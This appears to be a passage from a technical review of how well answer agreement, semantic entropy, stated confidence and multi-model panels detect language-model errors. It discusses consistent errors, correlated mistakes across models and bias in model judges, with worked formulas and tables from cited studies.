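In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a looser filter for general-knowledge questions. They accepted a rewording if its embedding similarity to the original was between 0.6 and 0.95. The upper limit removed near copies. The general encoders in Spaanderman and colleagues' comparison scored opposite tumour findings within that range, so a filter like this could accept a rewording that reverses the question's meaning.

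Tong and colleagues combined the answers to three rewordings and also built a better way to group answers, using exact matches, embeddings and entailment together. They tried each change alone and then both, with two models and three question sets:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard semantic entropy | 0.70 |
| With reworded questions | 0.70 |
| With better grouping | 0.77 |
| With both | 0.79 |

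Better grouping raised the AUROC in all six combinations, while rewording alone lowered it in three. Rewording may lower it by producing more varied answers, which give a weak judge more chances to make mistakes.

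## When a model's answers do agree, how often are they right?

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, even a judge that compares answers perfectly can't reveal the error. Researchers have used two methods to measure how often this happens. Some separated the errors a model repeated from those that varied between answers, and tested semantic entropy on each kind. Others used multiple-choice and numerical questions, whose answers code can compare, so a judge's mistakes can't affect the result.

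### Semantic entropy in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues reported that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. Entropy computed over wordings averaged 0.691. P(True), a method that shows the model its answer next to some alternatives and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True", averaged 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal numbers to predict whether an answer is right averaged 0.687.

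The test counted all wrong answers, including consistent errors. The classifier could have caught those errors, which semantic entropy cannot, yet it did worse. Farquhar and colleagues therefore thought that confabulations made up a large part of the mistakes. That is plausible for the models they used, but the evidence is indirect, because their classifier may have been weak. Semantic entropy can also do worse in specialised fields. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports an average score of 0.70 for it on a set of medical questions, although no other method scored higher on them.

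### The same wrong answer sixteen times

Tan and colleagues measured consistent and scattered errors separately. They count an error as consistent if the wrong answer and fifteen further samples all mean the same thing, and as scattered otherwise.

In one example from Tan and colleagues, a model kept naming aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal. The right answer is magnesium, but they found blogs and articles with the same mistake, and such pages may have been in the training data. In another example, a model kept answering that the moon is new when the Earth is between the moon and the sun. The moon is full then, but the two phases are easy to mix up.

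The researchers used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions, one on trivia and one on science. For each combination they built two test sets of equal size, one in which every wrong answer was a consistent error and one in which none was. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the eight combinations:

| Method | Scattered errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
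| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier on the model's internal numbers | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on scattered errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent ones. The other methods also scored lower on consistent errors, but their scores fell less. The classifier did best, and improved when Tan and colleagues added a second model's internal numbers.

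The low AUROCs for semantic entropy follow almost directly from the definition. A consistent error has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, so it can tie with a right answer but never have a higher entropy. Ties count as half, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5, and it drops below 0.5 if some right answers come with varied samples. Two of the eight values are slightly above 0.5, presumably because Tan and colleagues computed the entropy from ten samples but sorted the errors using fifteen.

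The same reasoning limits any score that depends only on which answers match. If a share u of the wrong answers are unanimous, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − u/2

If no errors are unanimous, a perfect ranking is possible. The limit falls to 0.85 if 30% of the errors are unanimous, and to 0.70 if 60% are. A better judge or entropy formula can't raise these limits.

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error on the trivia questions for nine models of different sizes:

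| Model | Consistent errors | Scattered errors | Consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

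They conclude that consistent errors stay level or increase as models grow, while scattered errors become much rarer. That is roughly right, but in these counts the increase stops at 7 or 8 billion parameters. Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, Llama's consistent errors fell by about a fifth and its scattered errors fell by more than half, so consistent errors still became a larger share of its errors.

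Mistakes by the judge, the entailment model that sorted the errors, affect both tables. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, so if the judge wrongly separated 1% of matching pairs, independently, it would break up 70% of the truly consistent sets. The real loss is probably much smaller, because short trivia answers are often worded identically, but the counts of consistent errors are more likely to be too low than too high. Wording could also explain part of the trend. If larger models phrase their answers more uniformly, the judge will wrongly separate fewer matching answers and count more of their errors as consistent.

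The counts also depend on the number of samples. As Tan and colleagues drew more answers, the number of consistent errors fell steeply at first and levelled off after about ten samples. Someone who asks a question only three times will therefore see more unanimous errors than the table shows.

### Fifty samples and no judge

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured agreement without using a model to judge whether answers matched. Fifty-three people from a graduate computer science course put questions to OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models and sampled fifty answers to each question, 265,000 in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

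Ding used Spearman's rank correlation to test whether the most common answer was more often right when it made up a larger share of the answers. This correlation is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they always rise together. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, so agreement always carried some information about correctness, but not much.

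Agreement was least informative for the largest model, gpt-4.1. On GPQA, it gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples for 77% of the questions, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Since 52% of all its majority answers were wrong, keeping only the high-agreement ones lowered the error rate by just four percentage points. Agreement was more informative for the smaller gpt-4.1-mini when it was prompted to reason step by step, with 28% of its high-agreement answers wrong, compared with 42% overall.

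Many of these errors recurred from person to person. For 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who asked, even though they wrote their own prompts. On average, only two or three people asked each question.

Some of the agreement came from an option's position rather than its content. If the options never move, a model that leans towards "C" can answer "C" fifty times whatever the question. In a separate test on 48 GPQA questions, Ding shuffled the options twice and sampled fifty answers each time. gpt-4.1-mini's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and gpt-4.1's for 56%. gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though with so few questions this estimate is rough. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, when an even spread would give 25%.

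Other apparent errors may be mistakes in the test. Ding found a minority of GPQA questions that seemed ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key, including one that the models consistently answered against the key. If the key is wrong, a capable model that gives the right answer every time appears to be making a consistent error. So the true figure is probably somewhat lower than 48%.

Agreement was more useful for saving computation. Ding simulated a program that stops sampling once the answers agree clearly enough. It used an average of 20 samples per question instead of 50, and its majority answers were wrong as often as with all 50. Stopping early works even when the agreed answer is wrong, because the remaining samples would mostly have repeated it.

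The gpt-4.1 models date from April 2025, and in most of these runs they answered without being told to reason first. Current models are more accurate and usually reason first, so the 48% doesn't apply to them.

### Measurements on newer models

Ding left out reasoning models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* covers them with Qwen3 models, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off, so that nothing else about the model changes. Each model answered every question eight times. The paper measures how likely two wrong answers to the same question are to match:

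C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers, n_a is the number that give a particular wrong answer a, and the sum runs over the distinct wrong answers. If three of five wrong answers match and the other two differ from them and from each other, C is 6/20, or 0.3.

With reasoning on, C rose in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it went from 0.38 to 0.51. But reasoning also made errors rarer, and the average share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement remained a good warning signal, though its AUROC for the smaller model fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on four other tests.

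The paper also explains why agreement looks weak on multiple-choice tests like GPQA. Some right answers there are lucky guesses, and no agreement score can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing right. If the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options, it knows a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers, and the highest possible AUROC is

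K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a)

Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 39% of GPQA questions correctly, which limits its AUROC to about 0.74. Its measured AUROC of 0.61 is still poor, but less so than if 1 were achievable.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They asked each question in its original form and in three variants, which might reword the question, translate it or reorder its options, and measured agreement among the four answers. Their counts imply that 5.8% of answers with an agreement of at least 0.8 were wrong, compared with 34% of the others and 8.7% overall. Their headline finding is that these high-agreement answers made up 60% of all wrong answers, but they also made up 90% of all answers.

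They also report that the rate of high-agreement errors barely changes with the threshold. They take this as evidence that the problem is structural, but much of the stability follows from how they score agreement. For multiple-choice questions, the score is 1 − H/log 4, where H is the entropy of the four answers. It equals 1 if all four match, 0.59 if three match, and 0.5 or less otherwise, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1 selects the same answers. The 23,170 observations also come from only 800 questions, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 23,170 independent observations.

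Two other recent tests used stricter definitions of agreement. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), an answer counted only if the model gave it in every order of the options, which rules out agreement based on position alone. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next passed this test on 46% of the questions and GLM-5.3-Flash on 35%. Wang and colleagues, whose check on the reasons behind unanimous medical answers came up earlier, also counted how many of those answers were wrong. The error rates in these studies vary enormously:

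| Model | Questions | What counts as agreement | Wrong when answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Expert-level medicine | 8 of 8 samples | 79% |
| gpt-4.1 | Graduate-level science | At least 40 of 50 samples | 48% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, step by step | Graduate-level science | At least 40 of 50 samples | 28% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash | Multiple choice | Same answer in every order | 18% |
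| Qwen3-8B | Medical exam (MedQA) | 8 of 8 samples | 13% |
| GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Finance | Score of at least 0.8 over 4 variants | 6% |

Much of this spread probably comes from how hard the questions were for the model. Let a be the accuracy, u the share of wrong answers that have high agreement, and v the share of right answers that do. Then

share wrong when answers agree = (1 − a)u / ((1 − a)u + av)

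In the finance test, a is 0.91, u is 0.60 and v is 0.93, which gives an error rate of 6% among unanimous answers. If u and v stayed the same, that rate would rise to 39% at 50% accuracy and 72% at 20% accuracy. A unanimous vote can therefore be strong evidence on easy questions and nearly worthless on hard ones, so to interpret it, a user needs to know roughly how often the model is right on questions of that kind.

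### Free-text answers from GPT-5.4

With free text, it is harder to tell whether the model repeated an error or the judge missed a difference. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy with GPT-5.4 on seven question sets and found AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.62, far below the 2024 average. Depending on the set, all the samples fell in one group for 39% to 99% of the questions the models got wrong.

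But an embedding model formed those groups, using similarity thresholds between 0.80 and 0.95, so false merges may explain part of the result. Pawar and colleagues also computed a graded score from the same similarities, without forming groups. On financial texts with easily confused names, semantic entropy scored 0.49 and the graded score 0.75. On photographs of handwritten cheques, they scored 0.50 and 0.77. The samples on these two sets must have differed in useful ways that the grouping hid.

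On two other datasets, even the graded score reached only 0.55 (reading comprehension) and 0.54 (finance and law). Consistent errors would produce such low scores, but so would an encoder that misses the one fact that differs between the answers. Anyone who sees a low AUROC for semantic entropy on a new model should therefore read some of the samples before concluding that the model repeats its errors.

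### Asking the model how sure it is

A model can also state its confidence along with its answer, which takes less computation than sampling several answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. The researchers then sampled three more answers to each question and measured how many matched the first. This agreement score had a much lower AUROC, 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet.

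DeepSeek made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers matched the wrong answer. By the formula above, that limits the AUROC of agreement to 0.78, so 0.765 is nearly the best possible result with those samples. For Sonnet, two of eight errors were unanimous and the limit was 0.875. With more samples, some of these errors might not have been unanimous, so the comparison puts agreement at a slight disadvantage.

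It is also very small, with only 17 errors from both models together. Automatic matching had marked 26 answers wrong, but Meyer and colleagues checked these by hand, found that seven were right, and dropped one disputed question that accounted for two more.

Stated confidence has done less well on harder questions. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that gpt-4.1-mini's stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.21 with correctness, compared with 0.31 for agreement, but the margins of error were wide enough to reverse the order. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and they gave 72% of their wrong answers a rating of at least 80. That share fell to about 50% when disputed answers were provisionally rescored.

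A model's stated confidence also depends on how the user asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for a confidence rating, the ratings of between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Still, stated confidence has one advantage over agreement, because it can differ between two unanimous answers.

### Questions about common misconceptions

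TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat a popular mistake, so it is close to a worst case for agreement. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC for semantic entropy on these questions of 0.58 with Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 with three other models. Their explanation is that a model that has absorbed a misconception states it confidently, so any score based on its output reflects what the model has absorbed, not whether it is true.

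A classifier that used Qwen2-7B's internal numbers scored 0.94 on the same questions, which suggests that the model holds information about the error that its answers don't reveal. The comparison isn't quite even, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and was applied to prepared right and wrong answers rather than the model's own. Classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA also did poorly on other question sets, with average AUROCs from 0.39 to 0.66. The models in this test are small and old (two are versions of GPT-2), so we can infer little about current models from the exact figures.

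### Why fewer errors can be harder to detect

Repeated sampling shows how strongly a model prefers one answer. If it has a 0.95 probability of giving one wrong answer, about 47 of fifty samples will contain that answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) tests how much of the agreement on wrong answers such preferences can explain. These preferences explained nearly all of it for the open-weight models and less for gpt-4.1, although the difference may be due to different sampling procedures. A strong preference may come from many reliable sources in the training data or from one popular mistake, and the samples look the same in both cases.

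Disagreement also reflects how hard a question is. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, compared the semantic entropy of a model's answers to mathematics problems with the share of other models that got the same problem wrong. The rank correlation was about 0.51 on both problem sets. Among problems the model solved correctly, it was still 0.40 on one set and 0.48 on the other. High entropy therefore often means that a question was hard but the model still got it right, and an error on a question that most models find easy may not produce high entropy.

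Whether a model's answers agree can depend on which ones are compared. In an example from Bao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B got an easy algebra problem wrong, then chose the right option for all seven variants of it. They list this as consistent but incorrect because their score compares only the answers to the seven variants with each other. A check that also included the original answer would have found the disagreement.

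Comparing a model's answers can reveal an error only if the error is arbitrary enough to change from sample to sample. Larger models make far fewer arbitrary errors, but their consistent errors decline more slowly or not at all. As models get larger, a growing share of their remaining errors therefore can't be detected by checking for agreement, even though their answers are more reliable overall.

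Suppose an older and a newer model each answer 1,000 questions. The older one gets 400 wrong, 40 of them unanimously, and 360 of its 600 right answers are unanimous. The newer one gets 50 wrong, 30 of them unanimously, and 900 of its 950 right answers are unanimous. The highest possible AUROC falls from 0.95 for the older model to 0.70 for the newer one. Keeping only the unanimous answers cuts the error rate from 40% to 10% for the older model, but only from 5% to 3% for the newer one.

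## Is agreement between different models stronger evidence?

If a model gives the same wrong answer fifty times, its consistency doesn't reveal the error, but a different model might answer correctly. Asking several models could catch errors that repeated sampling of one model misses. How many it catches depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the case for asking several advisers. His theorem concerns a question with two possible answers. If voters err independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

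Suppose three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 78%. A unanimous answer is better evidence. All three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time, so about 7% of their unanimous answers are wrong.

Now suppose the advisers all give the same answer on half of the questions, as if they had copied one another, and answer independently on the other half. Each adviser is still right 70% of the time.

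| Advisers | Errors | Majority right | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Independent | 78% | 7% |
| 3 | Copied on half the questions | 74% | 24% |
| 9 | Independent | 90% | 0.05% |
| 9 | Copied on half the questions | 80% | 29% |

Copying lowers the accuracy of the vote somewhat, but it lowers the reliability of unanimous answers far more. In the case with copying, a unanimous answer from nine advisers is even less reliable than one from three. Nine independent advisers rarely all agree, so nearly all of their unanimous answers come from the questions on which they copied.

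Correlated errors don't always make a majority vote less accurate. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes three advisers who are all right 50% of the time, split two to one in favour of the right answer 30% of the time, and are all wrong 20% of the time. Each adviser is right 70% of the time and the majority 80%, slightly more often than if their errors were independent. But 29% of their unanimous answers are wrong.

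Repeated samples from one model, drawn with the same prompt and settings, are independent, as the theorem requires. The theorem also requires each sample to be right more than half the time, but a model that makes a consistent error on a question is right less than half the time. A different model may be more likely to answer that question correctly.

### Larger panels look more divided

Someone who consults several models sees how they voted but not who is right. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often such a user will see a split, which they define as at least two votes on each side. For K independent advisers with accuracy p, and q = 1 − p, the chance is

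P(split) = 1 − q^(K−1)(Kp + q) − p^(K−1)(Kq + p)

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. If twenty advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but the user still sees a split 61% of the time.

A split can become more likely than a correct majority only when advisers are less than 80% accurate. At 70% accuracy, this first happens with fourteen advisers, when the chance of a split is 95% and the chance of a correct majority is 94%. At 60% accuracy, it first happens with six. As the number of advisers K grows, the chance of no split shrinks roughly like p^K and the chance of a wrong majority like (4pq)^(K/2), where p is each adviser's accuracy and q = 1 − p. The two shrink at the same rate when p = 4q, which means p = 0.8.

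Some dissent is therefore normal and doesn't mean the majority is wrong, though a narrow majority is weaker evidence than a wide one. If fourteen independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, split eight to six, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

Too little dissent can be a sign that advisers make the same errors. Sasahara and colleagues simulated fourteen advisers with 70% accuracy whose errors were correlated. The share of questions on which the advisers split fell from 95% to 82.5% under mild correlation and to 63% under stronger correlation. All fourteen were wrong together on one question in 2,000 under mild correlation and one in 66 under stronger correlation, compared with one in twenty million for independent advisers.

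However, a shortage of splits doesn't prove that the advisers share errors. If half the questions are easy (89% accuracy) and half are close to a coin toss (51%), the average accuracy is still 70%, but independent advisers split on only 73% of questions. A test for independence based on splits therefore has to account for how hard each question is.

### Two measures of shared error

Real models share some errors, but estimates of how many depend on what researchers count as a shared error. Tan and colleagues checked how many of Qwen2.5 7B's consistent errors five other models also made. They counted an error as shared only if the other model gave the same wrong answer in all its samples.

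| Second model | Share of the trivia errors it also made | Share of the science errors it also made |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.6% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.2% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.4% | 15.9% |

Even the highest figure, 28.7%, leaves more than 70% of the errors unshared, whereas repeated sampling reveals none of them.

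Ding found what looks like the opposite in a small exploratory check. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the graduate-level science questions, which have four options each. gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. gpt-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both got wrong, and the same one as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12.

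To estimate how often this would happen by chance, Ding shuffled the models' wrong answers among the questions, which preserved any preference for a particular letter. The expected rates were 31%, 38% and 27%. The results for Haiku and Sonnet were clearly above chance, but the result for Opus could be luck.

The two measures have different denominators. Tan and colleagues divided by all of the first model's consistent errors, including those on questions that the second model got right. Ding divided only by the questions that both models got wrong. The two are linked:

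share of A's errors that B repeats = (share of A's errors on which B is also wrong) × (share of those with the same wrong answer)

Suppose model A gets 100 questions wrong. Model B is also wrong on 40 of them and gives the same wrong answer as A on 27. The same 27 answers sound reassuring when reported as 27% of A's errors, but alarming when reported as 68% of the questions both models got wrong.

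The results may still differ somewhat after this adjustment. Overall, gpt-4.1 was wrong on about 52% of these science questions. At that rate, it would have missed about 24 of the 46. The ten shared errors would be roughly 42% of those, above Tan and colleagues' highest figure. The higher share is unsurprising because a four-option question has only three wrong answers, and Ding compared the models' most common answers without requiring every sample to match.

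Users need to know how often two models that agree are wrong, which neither figure gives directly. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. They are both wrong on eight questions and give the same wrong answer on five of those. Both are right on 68 questions, so they agree on 73. Five of those 73 shared answers (7%) are wrong, compared with 20% of one model's answers. If the models' errors were independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, about 2% of shared answers would be wrong. Agreement between models can therefore be useful evidence even when most of their joint errors match, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

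Comparing different models can also produce more false splits, because one model may reply with a name and another with a paragraph.

### Letting a second model read the answer

Tan and colleagues found a way to use a second model without comparing its answers. They gave it the question and the first model's answer, and trained a classifier on its internal numbers, as they had done with the first model. They then combined the two classifiers' scores:

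score = (1 − λ) × (first model's score) + λ × (second model's score)

They chose the weight λ on a separate set of questions. The AUROC on consistent errors rose from 0.81 to 0.86, averaged over the eight combinations of model and question set. When they trained the classifiers on one question set and tested them on the other, it rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

The second model's size mattered more than its family. The AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5 7B's consistent errors on trivia questions was 0.87 without a second model, 0.94 with Qwen2.5 72B and 0.95 with Llama 3.1 70B. With 3-billion-parameter models, it was 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama. A model from another family helped slightly more than one from the same family. Larger models perhaps helped more because they are more likely to know the right answer.

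This method needs labelled answers for training and access to the internal numbers of both models, so a user of a commercial chatbot can't apply it.

### Hundreds of models compared

Two large studies from 2025 measured shared errors more broadly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 349 models to 12,032 from another. Like Ding, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. The average was 60% on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

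When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall, even if they came from different companies. According to the regression for the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong. This rises to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

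Models sold under different brand names can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Agreement between these two models would add almost no evidence beyond one model's answer alone.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure similar to Cohen's kappa (κ) that also uses the probabilities each model gives to the options. Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option if each draws from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they answered independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models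 that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree 0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 65% of the time by chance. If they agree 80% of the time, κ is 0.42.

Goel and colleagues found that κ rose as models became more capable, which matches the regression by Kim and colleagues. The models in both studies are at least a year and a half old. If the trend has continued, today's strongest models get fewer questions wrong but have a larger proportion of their errors in common.

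### Hard questions or shared habits?

Models could choose the same wrong answer because they learned the same mistake from similar training data, or because the question is hard or one wrong option is especially plausible. Any group of test-takers would tend to get such a question wrong together. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this.

The effect could be large. If one wrong option attracts 75% of all errors and the other two attract 12.5% each, two models that err independently will match on 59% of their joint errors, almost exactly the average on the first leaderboard. Goel and colleagues' measure has a similar weakness. Suppose independent models are always right on the same half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the rest. They are 80% accurate overall, and κ is 0.15 even though they share no bias.

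Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this explanation on the task that an entailment judge performs. Nine models from seven families labelled each of 1,000 sentence pairs as entailment, neutral or contradiction. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, so Kohli could use their majority label as the right answer and their disagreement as a measure of difficulty.

The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

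n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. With nine judges, this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2. The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of them (9%), whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

Kohli then simulated nine independent judges with the same error rates as the real ones at each of three levels of difficulty. Their majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of this gap, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three. On two similar datasets, at least 66% of the gap remained unexplained. Even on pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

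Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each pair and found that they were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes. By the formula, the correlation between these labels is about 0.08, far below the models' 0.39. Because the draws were independent, that correlation comes from some pairs being harder than others.

This is good evidence that difficulty for people doesn't explain most of the shared errors. Some pairs may still be hard for models in particular, and some of the "errors" may reflect a different reading of the labels. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", which suggests that they share a stricter idea of what contradicts what. Confusing "neutral" with "contradiction" wouldn't affect how answers are grouped under the strict rule, because both labels keep two answers apart.

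Models may agree on a wrong answer because they share training data or because the question includes a tempting wrong option. The answer is equally wrong for the user either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Using more varied models could help with errors from shared training data, while a question that misleads every model has to be checked against a source outside the panel.

### Eight models reviewing conference papers

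In December 2026, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues reported a test on a more open-ended task than multiple-choice questions or sentence labels. Eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes the test.

The eight reviews combined still missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers pointed out. The whole panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would together. This resembles Kohli's result that nine judges were equivalent to two independent votes, but the units differ, because human reviewers also make mistakes and may share some of them.

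The researchers also asked nine models to decide whether each paper should be accepted. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI-written reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected, but most recommended rejection after reading the human reviews.

The conference's decision isn't a perfect standard, and the comparison favours the human reviews. The conference had those same reviews when it made its decision, so models that read them could predict it more easily. Some of the difference between 11.2% and 5.8% probably comes from this advantage rather than from errors the AI reviewers shared. The missed weaknesses are stronger evidence of shared blind spots, although human reviewers also miss things, and this measure gave no credit for problems that only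 the models noticed.

### Errors that come from the shared set-up

Different models can also fail together because they all depend on the same software. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examines four systems that searched companies' annual reports for debt covenants, which are promises to lenders, such as keeping debt below a certain threshold. Other models read 420 of the reports in full to find what all four systems had missed. All four missed the threshold in an estimated one of every eight reports that stated one.

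The study traced sixteen of these shared misses to their source. Each came from a rule that the four systems had in common, such as a rule for selecting passages, accepting quotations, reading numbers, or deciding what counts as a threshold. In none of the sixteen had the models simply overlooked a clause in their input.

The same can happen when several models answer a medical question using a search tool. If the tool gives them all the same outdated guideline, they may all recommend the same outdated dose, and using models from more companies wouldn't help.

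### When the judge resembles the models it compares

The sameness judge is another shared part of the check. It often comes from the same company as the models that wrote the answers, or learned from similar data, and research on models that grade answers suggests that this could matter. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, less accurate models got too much credit because errors they shared with the key were marked correct. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company as the one that supplied the key.

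Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without a reference answer, whether free-text answers from a range of models were right. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Models similar to the judge also tend to be more accurate, but after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers to be right and only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

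Newer judges don't always favour their own model family. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on scientific paper reviews written by systems built on models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. On average, the judges were about one percentage point less favourable to their own family's reviews in astrophysics, and showed no clear preference in machine learning. But the test compares the judges with one another, so it can't detect a preference that all three share.

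These judges had to decide whether something was true or good. Judging whether two answers mean the same thing is easier, because the judge doesn't need to know which one is right. Mistakes are most likely when telling the answers apart takes specialist knowledge. For example, hydralazine lowers blood pressure and hydroxyzine treats itching and anxiety, but their names are easy to confuse. Suppose a model that confuses them names hydralazine in six replies and hydroxyzine in four. If the same model then judges the replies, it may treat the two names as the same drug and count all ten replies as agreeing.

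This problem wouldn't show up in a judge's overall accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and on 100 of them the answering model switches between two things it confuses. If a judge with unrelated weaknesses makes 50 mistakes, spread evenly across the questions, about five will fall on those 100. A judge that shares the answering model's confusions might also make 50 mistakes, all of them on those 100. Both judges are 95% accurate, but the second misses about ten times as many of the disagreements caused by the model's confusion.

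In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether models apply a concept the same way when writing and when judging. They asked a model to produce something with a certain property, then asked it whether its output had that property. In one case, Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch and listed its attributes, then denied that the line had all of them. The tests covered ten models and 491 concepts, and consistency varied widely between models.

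The researchers then compared these scores with a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models that were more consistent between writing and judging also reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on a medical exam. They estimated that a 0.2 increase in consistency score was associated with about 25% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

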